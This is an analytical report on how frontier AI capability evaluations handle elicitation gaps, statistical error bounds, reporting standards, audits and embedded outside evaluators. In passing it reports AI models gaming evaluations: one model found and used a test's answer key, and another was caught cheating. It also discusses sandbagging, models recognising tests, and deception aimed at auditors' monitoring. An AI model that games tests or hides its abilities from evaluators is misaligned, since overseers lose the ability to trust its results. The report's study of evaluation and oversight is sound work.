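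The safeguards also have to work. If attackers can easily bypass a filter, the underestimate may not change the developer's decision, but the public is still at risk.

The main drawback of restricting models as a precaution is that legitimate users lose access. If a developer restricts ten models that each have an 18% chance of being over the cutoff, as in the worked example, about two on average will be dangerous and eight will be harmless. Legitimate users can lose access even when a model is classified correctly. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Many of the people turned away will be trying to protect their own systems.

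Precaution also makes it harder to learn from past evaluations. If a developer never commits to a finding, nobody can later check whether it was correct, so the developer doesn't build the record of accuracy that Measure 4.1 expects it to consider.

### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, though this was for its May 2025 policy, not the 2026 rewrite.

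One criterion is whether a company explains how its elicitation methods match the effort of realistic attackers. OpenAI scored 90% for describing several methods in expert detail, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, and five companies scored zero. A related criterion is whether the company accounts for improvements after training, such as fine-tuning and better harnesses. No company scored above 50% on this, and seven of the twelve scored 10% or less.

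Scores were lower for risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how much risk a company will accept and how its thresholds and safeguards keep risk below that level. The median was 17%, and the best score, OpenAI's, was 28%. No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on quantitative capability thresholds, and none scored above 10% on quantitative targets for safeguards against misuse.

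A company can therefore do well on elicitation without having any stated basis for deciding how far below a threshold is far enough.

These scores measure how fully a document describes a practice, not how good the practice is. A company might work more or less carefully than its framework suggests. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the scoring involved judgement.

### Should the margin be a number?

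Developers have a serious argument for relying on judgement. Anthropic says nobody can yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. Fixed rules can also interfere with careful evaluation. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months, and the company once finished three days late because staff were still improving the elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months so that nobody would rush the work to meet a deadline. A margin chosen without good evidence could cause a similar problem, since staff might concentrate on meeting the margin and overlook better evidence about the model.

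Competition is another reason. As Stelling and colleagues report, the Frontier Model Forum warns that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals use weaker safeguards. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But GovAI also worries that others will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

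Critics reply that outsiders can't check a commitment that depends on judgement. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit tolerance lets people see when a company lowers its standards, whereas words such as "severe" and "acceptable" can fit almost any decision. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the framework's second version an improvement but "underspecified", partly because the sections on safeguards generally don't state how much assurance OpenAI needs.

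xAI provides a good example of why numbers matter. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests, and in August it published a final framework without them. This doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but outsiders could notice the change only because the draft was specific.

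Companies may also have a legal reason to avoid numbers. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, and it is much easier to show that a developer broke a numerical commitment than a vague one. Stelling and colleagues respond that this legal risk is part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide.

The critics are right that a margin can be useful even if nobody can prove it is the right size. Once Anthropic had committed to a sixfold buffer, for example, it had to disclose that its tests had not established that buffer. Nobody could have caught it falling short of a vague standard like "sufficiently far away" that way. But the number was a poor choice, because Anthropic could not reliably measure how far a model was from the threshold in effective compute.

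A margin would be easier to check if it were stated in points on a named test, with a stated token budget and harness. The developer could still change the margin, but would have to do so before seeing the next result and explain why. It could also apply stricter safeguards than the margin required if other evidence was worrying. It would give up only the freedom to decide after the test that a smaller margin was enough.

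The Code already contains part of what this would need. Under Measure 7.2, a developer must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision, details its safety margins, and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The AI Office could use these reports to compare margins between developers and question those that can't support theirs. The public will see less, since developers have to publish only summaries, and only when necessary to reduce risks.

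## How should error bounds be reported?

A safety margin stated in points is useful only if readers know how uncertain the score is. Evaluators who report uncertainty usually give a confidence interval. That interval covers only sampling noise, one of the five kinds of error, but readers can easily mistake it for a bound on all five.

### What a confidence interval covers

The model in the worked example solved 45 of 100 hacking tasks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 55%. If evaluators drew many new sets of 100 tasks and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true success rate, which is the rate the model would achieve across the whole pool of similar tasks with the same prompts, tools and token limit.

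Chance affects both which tasks end up in the test and how each attempt turns out, since a model may solve a task once and fail it the next time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that repeating the same tasks reduces only the noise from individual attempts. In an example where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, running each task twice instead of once cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Running each task four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds without adding new tasks.

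NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of questions they represent in its 2026 guidance on statistical models. A threshold finding needs accuracy on the wider population, because an attacker will face problems that aren't in the test.

The interval leaves out any error that would recur every time the evaluator repeated the test, such as one caused by a missing tool, a faulty grader or a poor proxy. Adding tasks can make the interval more misleading. With 1,000 tasks and the same 45% score, it would narrow to about 42% to 48%. If better tools would have raised the score to 53%, the narrower interval would exclude that figure, which the wider one happened to include.

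*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which the uncertainty from elicitation is much larger than the statistical uncertainty. A model averages 47.3% with standard elicitation, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. With better software, larger time and token limits, and the best of five answers, it reaches 63.7%. The interval was correct for standard elicitation, but a reader who took 52.5% as the most the model could do would be wrong by at least 11 points.

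### When tasks are related

The usual standard error treats every task as a separate draw. This is wrong if a test asks several questions about one passage of text, or sets several tasks on one simulated network, because a model that does well on one will tend to do well on the others. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which can be written as

*clustered standard error = √(SE² + C / n²)*

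Here *SE* is the usual standard error and *n* is the number of tasks. Each task's deviation is its score minus the average score, and *C* is the sum of the products of each task's deviation with that of every other task in its group. These products roughly cancel if results within a group are unrelated, but if the results rise and fall together, *C* is positive and the standard error grows.

The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the usual one. Suppose the 100 hacking tasks are split evenly across 20 networks, and the model always solves either all five tasks on a network or none of them. The evaluator then has only 20 independent results, and the standard error is about 11 points instead of 5. Even with no elicitation gap, the chance that the true rate is above the 60% cutoff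 rises from 0.1% to about 9%.

Comparing two models on the same tasks has the opposite effect, because part of the noise cancels if both models find the same tasks hard. The Frontier Model Forum calls a comparison between a new model and one that developers have already evaluated a "relative capability assessment". If each model has a standard error of 5 points and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is also 5 points. An outsider who has only the two totals must treat them as independent and gets about 7 points, so developers should publish the correlation or the results for each task.

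### Small tests

Miller's method relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Tests of specialised skills are often too small for this approximation to work well. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of tests for which they knew the true success rate. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The clustered standard error didn't solve the problem on small tests with related questions.

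The method doesn't work when a model fails every task. The standard error is then zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the evaluator had proved that the model could never succeed. A developer would especially like to use a score of zero to support a rule-out claim.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

*(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)*

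where *p̂* is the measured success rate, *n* is the number of independent attempts, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. It contains every true rate that would make the measured rate reasonably unsurprising. For 45 successes in 100, it is almost the same as the bell-curve interval, so the approximation did little harm in the worked example. The two methods diverge when the test is small or the score is close to 0 or 100%. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual method works for tests with thousands of questions, but their alternatives are no harder to apply and perform as well there.

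For a model that never succeeds, the upper limit is easy to calculate directly. Suppose it fails 30 independent attempts at a hacking task. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%*

The evaluator can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 9.5% with the elicitation used. This bound doesn't apply to other elicitation, because adding one missing tool might raise the rate from zero to 50%. Even without better elicitation, an attacker with a 9.5% success rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Lowering the upper bound to 1% at the same confidence level would take 299 failures in a row.

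The limit also depends on the attempts being independent. If the 30 attempts were ten at each of three tasks, and the model either can or can't do a given task, the evaluator has only three independent results. The upper limit on the share of such tasks the model can do is then about 63%.

Small samples also make progress hard to measure. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 runs, and in May that a later checkpoint (a version saved further into training) had finished it in 6 of 10. The 95% Wilson intervals for these success rates are about 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%. An interval for the difference, calculated from those two, runs from 12 percentage points worse to 60 percentage points better.

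Chance could explain much of the apparent doubling. If both versions had the same success rate and nine of the 20 runs succeeded, they would differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time. Yet if every success rate was equally likely before the test, as Bowyer and colleagues assume, there is about a 90% chance that the later version is better. An improvement is therefore likely, but its size is very uncertain.

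This uncertainty may not matter for a threshold finding, because three successes already show that the model can complete that simulated attack. The intervals matter more for estimating how reliable the model is or how fast such models are improving.

### When the interval includes both answers

A result can be "not significant" without being reassuring, as in the laboratory trial with 153 novices (Hong and colleagues, 2026). An unplanned (post-hoc) analysis estimated that help from mid-2025 models multiplied success by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The help might therefore have reduced success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

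If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits these figures, there is about an 85% chance that the models helped and a 13% chance that they at least doubled success. By the same rough calculation, a trial would need about 560 people to clearly distinguish an estimate of 1.4 from no effect. Post-hoc estimates deserve extra caution because researchers can choose the analysis after seeing the data.

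Whether the interval includes 1 matters if the question is whether AI helped at all, but a claim that rules out an unacceptable effect needs the upper end of the interval to be below the cutoff. If a framework treated a doubling of success as unacceptable, this trial would leave the finding undetermined. Even a narrow interval would apply only to the models tested and to the way those novices used them.

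### What the reporting standards require

STREAM is the most detailed standard on elicitation. Its first version has 28 criteria and covers chemical and biological benchmarks. At a minimum, a developer must list the elicitation methods for each test, including how it prompted the model and whether the model had tools. For full marks, it must also give token or time limits, explain how it designed the prompts, and describe any fine-tuning data. Under a separate criterion, the developer reports which safeguards were active and, if refusals affected the score, how many there were.

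McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to state which scores would count as strong evidence for or against the capability, and whether they chose those scores before the test. Because these requirements cover only reporting, a developer could meet them all by fully describing a badly designed evaluation. None of the 28 criteria requires an estimate of the remaining elicitation gap.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) put more emphasis on the circumstances of an evaluation. They want evaluators to report what access they had, how much time, money and computing power they used, who chose them and who paid. These details help readers judge elicitation indirectly, since two days with a public version of a model will probably reveal less than two months with a helpful-only version.

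*The Evaluation Differential*, by Vishwarupe and colleagues, proposes an audit called TRACE, which ends with a restricted claim printed beside the original one. They apply it to an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was taking a web-research test called BrowseComp, found the answer key and used it. The score still shows what the model did on the test, but the developer can't use it to claim a level of skill in ordinary web research until someone repeats the tasks under conditions that resemble ordinary use.

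| | Elicitation | Chance error | When the finding no longer holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Methods for each test, with resource limits for full marks | An interval and its confidence level, with the number of runs for full marks | Results that would prove the conclusion wrong |
| Audit Cards | Access, safeguards, computing power, time and funding | Left to guidance on each type of test | Changes that would make the finding obsolete, and plans to repeat the test |
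| TRACE | Model version, tools, harness and query budget | Sample sizes and intervals, with the threshold fixed beforehand | A narrower claim, or the evidence needed to settle an undetermined one |

NIST's 2026 guidance on benchmark evaluations and statistical models is useful for statistical error. A statistical model can separate hard tasks from easy ones and estimate the noise more accurately, but it can't estimate the effect of a tool the evaluator never tried.

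The standards work best together. STREAM would give readers the set-up and the noise, Audit Cards would add the effort behind the set-up, and TRACE would limit the claim to what the evidence supports. A developer would still need to report the break-even gap, which is how much missed ability would change the finding.

### What developers disclose

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. None gave full details of elicitation, an example question, or concrete conditions under which its conclusion about the model's capabilities would be wrong. All three developers used some form of the same virology test. The Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals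 for it but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals.

OpenAI's report gave both o3 and the earlier o1 a virology score of 59%. OpenAI used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio later used its recommended format, in which the model must find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling. A note on the change of format might have prompted somebody to check for this, which a confidence interval around 59% would not have shown.

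Staufer and colleagues reviewed 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and early 2025 and scored how fully each one covered a set of topics, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.15 for evaluation methods but only 0.35 for access and resources, so readers could often learn roughly what the evaluators did but not how much effort they put in.

Developers may have improved since then, but more documents don't necessarily make a claim easier to check. In their NeurIPS proposal, Vishwarupe and colleagues consider the April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview an example of the most cooperative disclosure now available. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside groups published evaluations. But key parts of the risk assessment were redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the results behind the safety claims.

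Simple details can matter as much as long methods sections. A list of each model's tools, for example, would have revealed the error in GPT-6 Astra's biology score. The evaluation date is also easy to report, but only 18.4% of the full-text academic papers that Gringras and Salahshoor examined stated it. Without a date, readers can't tell whether better elicitation methods have appeared since the evaluation.

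### Security and teaching to the test

Full disclosure can be dangerous, because a tested set of prompts for getting round refusals or a dataset for training a model in virology would help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues therefore let developers leave sensitive details out of the report if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body. Under the NeurIPS proposal, a confidential panel would review material too dangerous to publish, and the claim would still have strong but qualified support.

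Publishing a test can leak the answers, but it can also spoil the test by letting a developer train a model to refuse or forget exactly the tested material. This would lower the score while leaving related dangerous knowledge in place. *The Evaluation Differential* warns of a similar problem with methods for detecting whether a model recognises a test, since training against a published method might remove the signs of recognition without changing how the model behaves. It recommends keeping some tests secret and changing them over time, but says this is only a partial solution.

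Neither danger justifies leaving out the number of tasks, the interval, the token limit, the staff hours or the count of refusals, because these numbers reveal almost nothing about how to build a weapon or pass the test. Attackers could learn from a curve of scores against token budgets whether spending more would help, but for hacking they could find that out cheaply themselves. Developers can usually publish how much effort they made and keep the prompts and training data private.

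Findings that depend on the private material are the hardest cases, because readers have to trust whoever reviewed it. The report should at least say who the reviewers were, what they saw and who paid them.

### A sample statement

This statement is for the invented model in the worked example, after a strong second team has looked for missed ability. The extra details are also invented.

> The model is below the capability threshold for hacking, given the 10% risk of error that the developer's framework set before the test. It attempted 100 unrelated tasks once each and solved 45. The 95% Wilson interval is 36% to 55% and covers chance variation only. The cutoff is 60%, so the break-even gap is 15 points. The evaluators used a helpful-only version with command-line tools and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The score stopped rising at 30 million, and the model refused no tasks. Two engineers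 checked the grading of all 100 tasks and found no errors. A second team then spent 400 hours on new prompts, tools and fine-tuning, and found no gap of 20 points. In earlier trials on other models, this team had detected 45 of 50 hidden gaps of that size and reported five false ones in 50 trials without such a gap. A government institute reviewed the prompts and training data, which the developer has not published for security reasons. The evaluators estimate an 8% chance that the attainable score is above 60%. Before the second team started, they gave a 10-point gap a probability of 35% and a 20-point gap a probability of 15%. The finding is undetermined for readers who would have given a 20-point gap a probability above about 24%. The estimate assumes that the tasks and the cutoff represent the threat accurately. The finding lapses after six months, or sooner if the developer trains the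 model further or releases its weights, if anyone finds a way to raise the score on these tasks, or if new evidence shows that the second team misses more than about 23% of 20-point gaps.

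## Who decides that an error is material, and what must follow?

Readers of the sample statement have to trust the engineers who checked the grading, the second team, the government institute and whoever estimated the probabilities. If one of them finds a mistake after publication, at present the developer usually decides whether it is material, and the developer also has the most to lose from that decision.

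### What each judge can see

A developer's own evaluators can read every failed attempt, compare versions of the model and rerun a test at short notice. They also know which elicitation methods they never had time to try. But they may have made the error themselves, and their colleagues may be waiting to release the model.

Internal auditors work for the company they audit but report to its board. Under Measure 8.1 of the EU Code, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, one person, supported by an internal audit function, assures the board that the company manages risk adequately. A different executive monitors the risks and must not also run research or product development. Brundage and colleagues still consider internal auditors too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance.

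An outside evaluator sees only what its contract allows. For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received remote access to the final model and a "railfree" version, along with the model's raw reasoning, a guide to OpenAI's harness, and answers to a questionnaire. That was enough for METR to catch the model cheating, but METR does not list the model's weights or training data among the things it received.

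A regulator sees mostly what the developer sends. Under the Code, the EU's AI Office receives an unredacted Model Report, which explains how the developer elicited and scored the model and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a crash had spoiled 10% of the attempts, five samples would include a spoiled one only 41% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, and 30 samples would raise the chance to about 96%. More samples would not show how much an untried elicitation technique would have raised the model's score.

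### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an outside audit. The level describes the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety, so an auditor could reach a high level of assurance that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | Typical length and access | What auditors can find | What they can still miss | Rough cost |
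|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months, with remote access to several versions of a model | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months, with deeper technical access, internal documents and staff interviews | Careless work and selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
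| AAL-3 (high) | Several years, with full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including secret major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous, with several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Even fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year |

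Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-year and that the two highest levels might be feasible in 2027, if serious investment began soon. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

When the elicitation gap is unknown, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. A typical AAL-1 conclusion is that three weeks of testing found no evidence of a dangerous ability. This gives limited support to a rule-out claim, which must exclude abilities that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal.

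At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the developer's evaluations, go beyond standard attacks, and investigate sandbagging with some access to the model's internals. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outsiders need such access because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use. The extra elicitation and the search for sandbagging are more useful than the reruns for judging the elicitation gap.

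The two highest levels mainly protect against dishonest companies. An honest company could pass an AAL-4 audit and still have a large elicitation gap if nobody had yet discovered the technique that would close it.

### A review without the cutoff

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, it asked METR and other outsiders to review its methods for trying to make the model dangerous through fine-tuning. METR's account of its review is a good example of an outsider looking for flaws that could change a conclusion.

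OpenAI limited recommendations to those that concerned elicitation or additional tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and were achievable within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR read an early draft of the study, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini.

METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o3 was close to the "High" threshold and had beaten the expert baseline on every biology test of the four except ProtocolQA, so an error there could matter more than one in the other tests. METR asked OpenAI to check the test and to train the model on more similar material, and OpenAI did both. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. It also added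 protocols with deliberate mistakes to the training data. Correcting the test would tend to lower scores and the extra training would tend to raise them, so judging either change alone could have been misleading.

OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR counts eight as adopted and one more as partly addressed. OpenAI followed five of the seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of the six on additional tests.

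The recommendation that OpenAI partly addressed was for clear criteria for rating a model "High". OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Without a cutoff, METR could not calculate a break-even gap. It could say which flaws OpenAI should fix, but not whether the flaws that remained were material.

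OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group made that judgement. It may well have been right, but an outsider who doesn't know the cutoff can review only the method. METR suggests that, as a practical compromise, a company share its current thresholds with outside reviewers before each evaluation.

### A sound conclusion on weak evidence

METR went further in spring 2026, when it reviewed part of an Anthropic Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The model had become too capable for most of the company's autonomy tests, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

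METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) grades each problem by its effect on the report's key conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion. A significant issue adds real uncertainty to some claim but doesn't overturn the conclusion, and a critical issue is likely to affect the conclusion. The critical grade is close to the working definition of a material error.

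The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "less than 50%". Every respondent could have put the chance at 40% and still chosen that answer, so the survey couldn't show that the risk was within a tolerance of 5% or 10%.

Five people initially gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. One of the five never answered the question directly, yet Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR rated this a significant issue in its original review, but dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

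METR found no critical issues and agreed that the risk was very low, but it wrote in its May summary that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish that (METR, 2026). METR relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a key field. Without that outside evidence, METR would have asked Anthropic for much more information and rated some issues critical if the answers were unconvincing.

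Some of the evidence that the conclusion still held existed only because Anthropic had already released the model, so nobody could have used it to decide on the release. METR's review is therefore good evidence that the finding was correct, and also that Anthropic had not justified it when it made that decision.

### Which audit opinion fits an unknown gap?

Financial auditors state their conclusions in one of four standard forms. ISA 705, one of the auditing standards that Brundage and colleagues cite, sets the rules for three of them. A problem is "pervasive" if it affects the accounts as a whole rather than just one part.

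| Opinion | What it means for accounts | A capability evaluation in the same position |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are right in all material respects | The gap is immaterial under every reasonable assumption |
| Qualified | The accounts are right except for one material problem that isn't pervasive | The evidence supports the findings on biology and AI research but not the one on hacking |
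| Adverse | The accounts contain material and pervasive errors | The corrected score is over the cutoff, but the developer still says the model is below the threshold |
| Disclaimer | The auditor lacks the evidence to give an opinion, and any undetected errors could be material and pervasive | Nobody can defend an estimate of the gap, and the whole finding depends on it |

An unknown elicitation gap usually calls for a disclaimer of opinion, or for a qualified opinion if the report covers several capabilities and the gap matters to only one. An adverse opinion would go too far, because an unknown gap is not evidence that the model is dangerous.

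Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. In finance, such a refusal normally leads to a qualified opinion, a disclaimer or the auditor's resignation rather than an adverse opinion. The equivalent for a capability evaluation would be to call the finding undetermined.

A disclaimer is more useful if it also states the break-even gap and what evidence would make an opinion possible.

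METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's report but rejected the evidence for it, and none of the four forms fits that verdict. AI auditors could express such a verdict by giving separate opinions on the finding and on the testing process, as American auditors of many listed companies do for accounts and internal controls.

### What must a developer do about an error?

The EU Code gives the most detailed answer. Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the risk. The Code doesn't define the phrase but gives examples. One is a material change in what the model can do, perhaps because users have given it new tools or more computing time. Others are a material improvement in evaluation methods and any development suggesting that the assessment was "materially inaccurate".

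This trigger is closer to the justification test than to the working definition. A developer that discovers its harness has been cutting attempts short may have to act before it knows the corrected score. The measure can also apply when the gap is unknown, because a new elicitation technique could undermine an old assessment before anyone has tried it on the assessed model.

The update must be based on a new full risk assessment and include a log of what changed and why. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the developer must strengthen its safeguards and assess the model again.

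Measure 1.3 requires a developer to reassess its safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or the developer's adherence to it. The reassessment covers past breaches and, where further breaches are likely, plans to prevent them. A wrong score on one test might require only a new Model Report, but a badly chosen cutoff, or a faulty harness used for every model, could also cast doubt on the framework.

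The deadlines are less strict than the duties. A developer should finish an update within "a reasonable amount of time" and send it to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it, so the fixed deadline starts only when the work is finished. The developer can sometimes take up to 15 business days longer if it supplies an interim report. American listed companies face a stricter rule for their accounts. Once they conclude that investors should no longer rely on published figures, they generally have four business days to say so, even if the corrected figures aren't ready. A developer could likewise announce at once that a finding is undetermined and publish the new score later.

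California's SB 53 bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk but doesn't define "materially". It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and it doesn't expressly require a developer to correct an evaluation result that turns out to be wrong. A developer that tested its model competently but honestly underestimated the model's capabilities would probably not have broken the law by publishing the result.

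Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit conclusion automatically lapse or drop to a lower status after a material change, but they acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on how large a change in capability must be to count as material.

Whatever the law requires, while the developer repeats the test it should restore the safeguards that apply when a finding is undetermined, and check other evaluations for the same fault. Restoring safeguards is much harder if the developer has already published the weights.

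### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. On 29 September both signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this kind of access. Outsiders have usually tested only the finished model, shortly before release, but a dangerous model may do harm inside the company long before that. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone can't assess.

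The companies and the evaluators then argued over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited sources who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly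 object to a redaction. This is an improvement on the spring review, when Anthropic had a general right to veto publication but did not use it.

OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments are narrower:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes.
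- A team from Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations for six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings, will analyse models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

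Critics say this falls short of what OpenAI promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet the pledge of employee-level access.

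As the companies describe them, none of the four assignments is to check whether a model is below a capability threshold in biology or hacking. Apollo's work could help with sandbagging, since it will examine whether evaluations can bring out subversion. SecureBio's ongoing review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report is much closer to a threshold check. But SecureBio has the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access and needs the company's approval to publish, so if SecureBio found a material error, Anthropic could keep the finding private, at least for now. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review.

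### Is outside judgement worth the trouble?

Outside evaluators are less likely to share the developer's blind spots and have less to gain from a release. The Frontier Model Forum thinks their assessments are particularly valuable for models near a threshold, though as a complement to internal work, not a replacement. Outside evaluators may still have conflicts of interest, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own. Even an unpaid evaluator may worry about losing access if it reports too many material errors.

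Financial ties add to the problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator, and already runs a joint business group with the firm. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

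Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An AI auditor with equal income from each client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and few companies build frontier models. Brundage and colleagues suggest the limit may have to be higher in AI and want research on ways to pay auditors without relying on the company under audit. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain work if companies adopted the proposal.

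A $1 million audit with only a 2% chance of preventing a mistaken clearance would still be worth its cost if the expected harm from that mistake exceeded $50 million. For weapons that could kill thousands, the expected harm would easily exceed that. The shortage of qualified people is a more serious limit than cost. METR is now working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect both companies' findings.

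Who decides should depend on which way the decision goes. The developer can respond fastest, so it should be free to declare an error material and tighten its safeguards without asking anyone. It should need an outsider's agreement to treat an error near a cutoff as immaterial, or to lift safeguards because an earlier score was too high, since the public bears the risk if the developer is wrong. The outsider would need to know the cutoff, have enough access to try its own elicitation, and be free to publish its reasons. A regulator should choose the outsider, or at least be able to reject the developer's choice.
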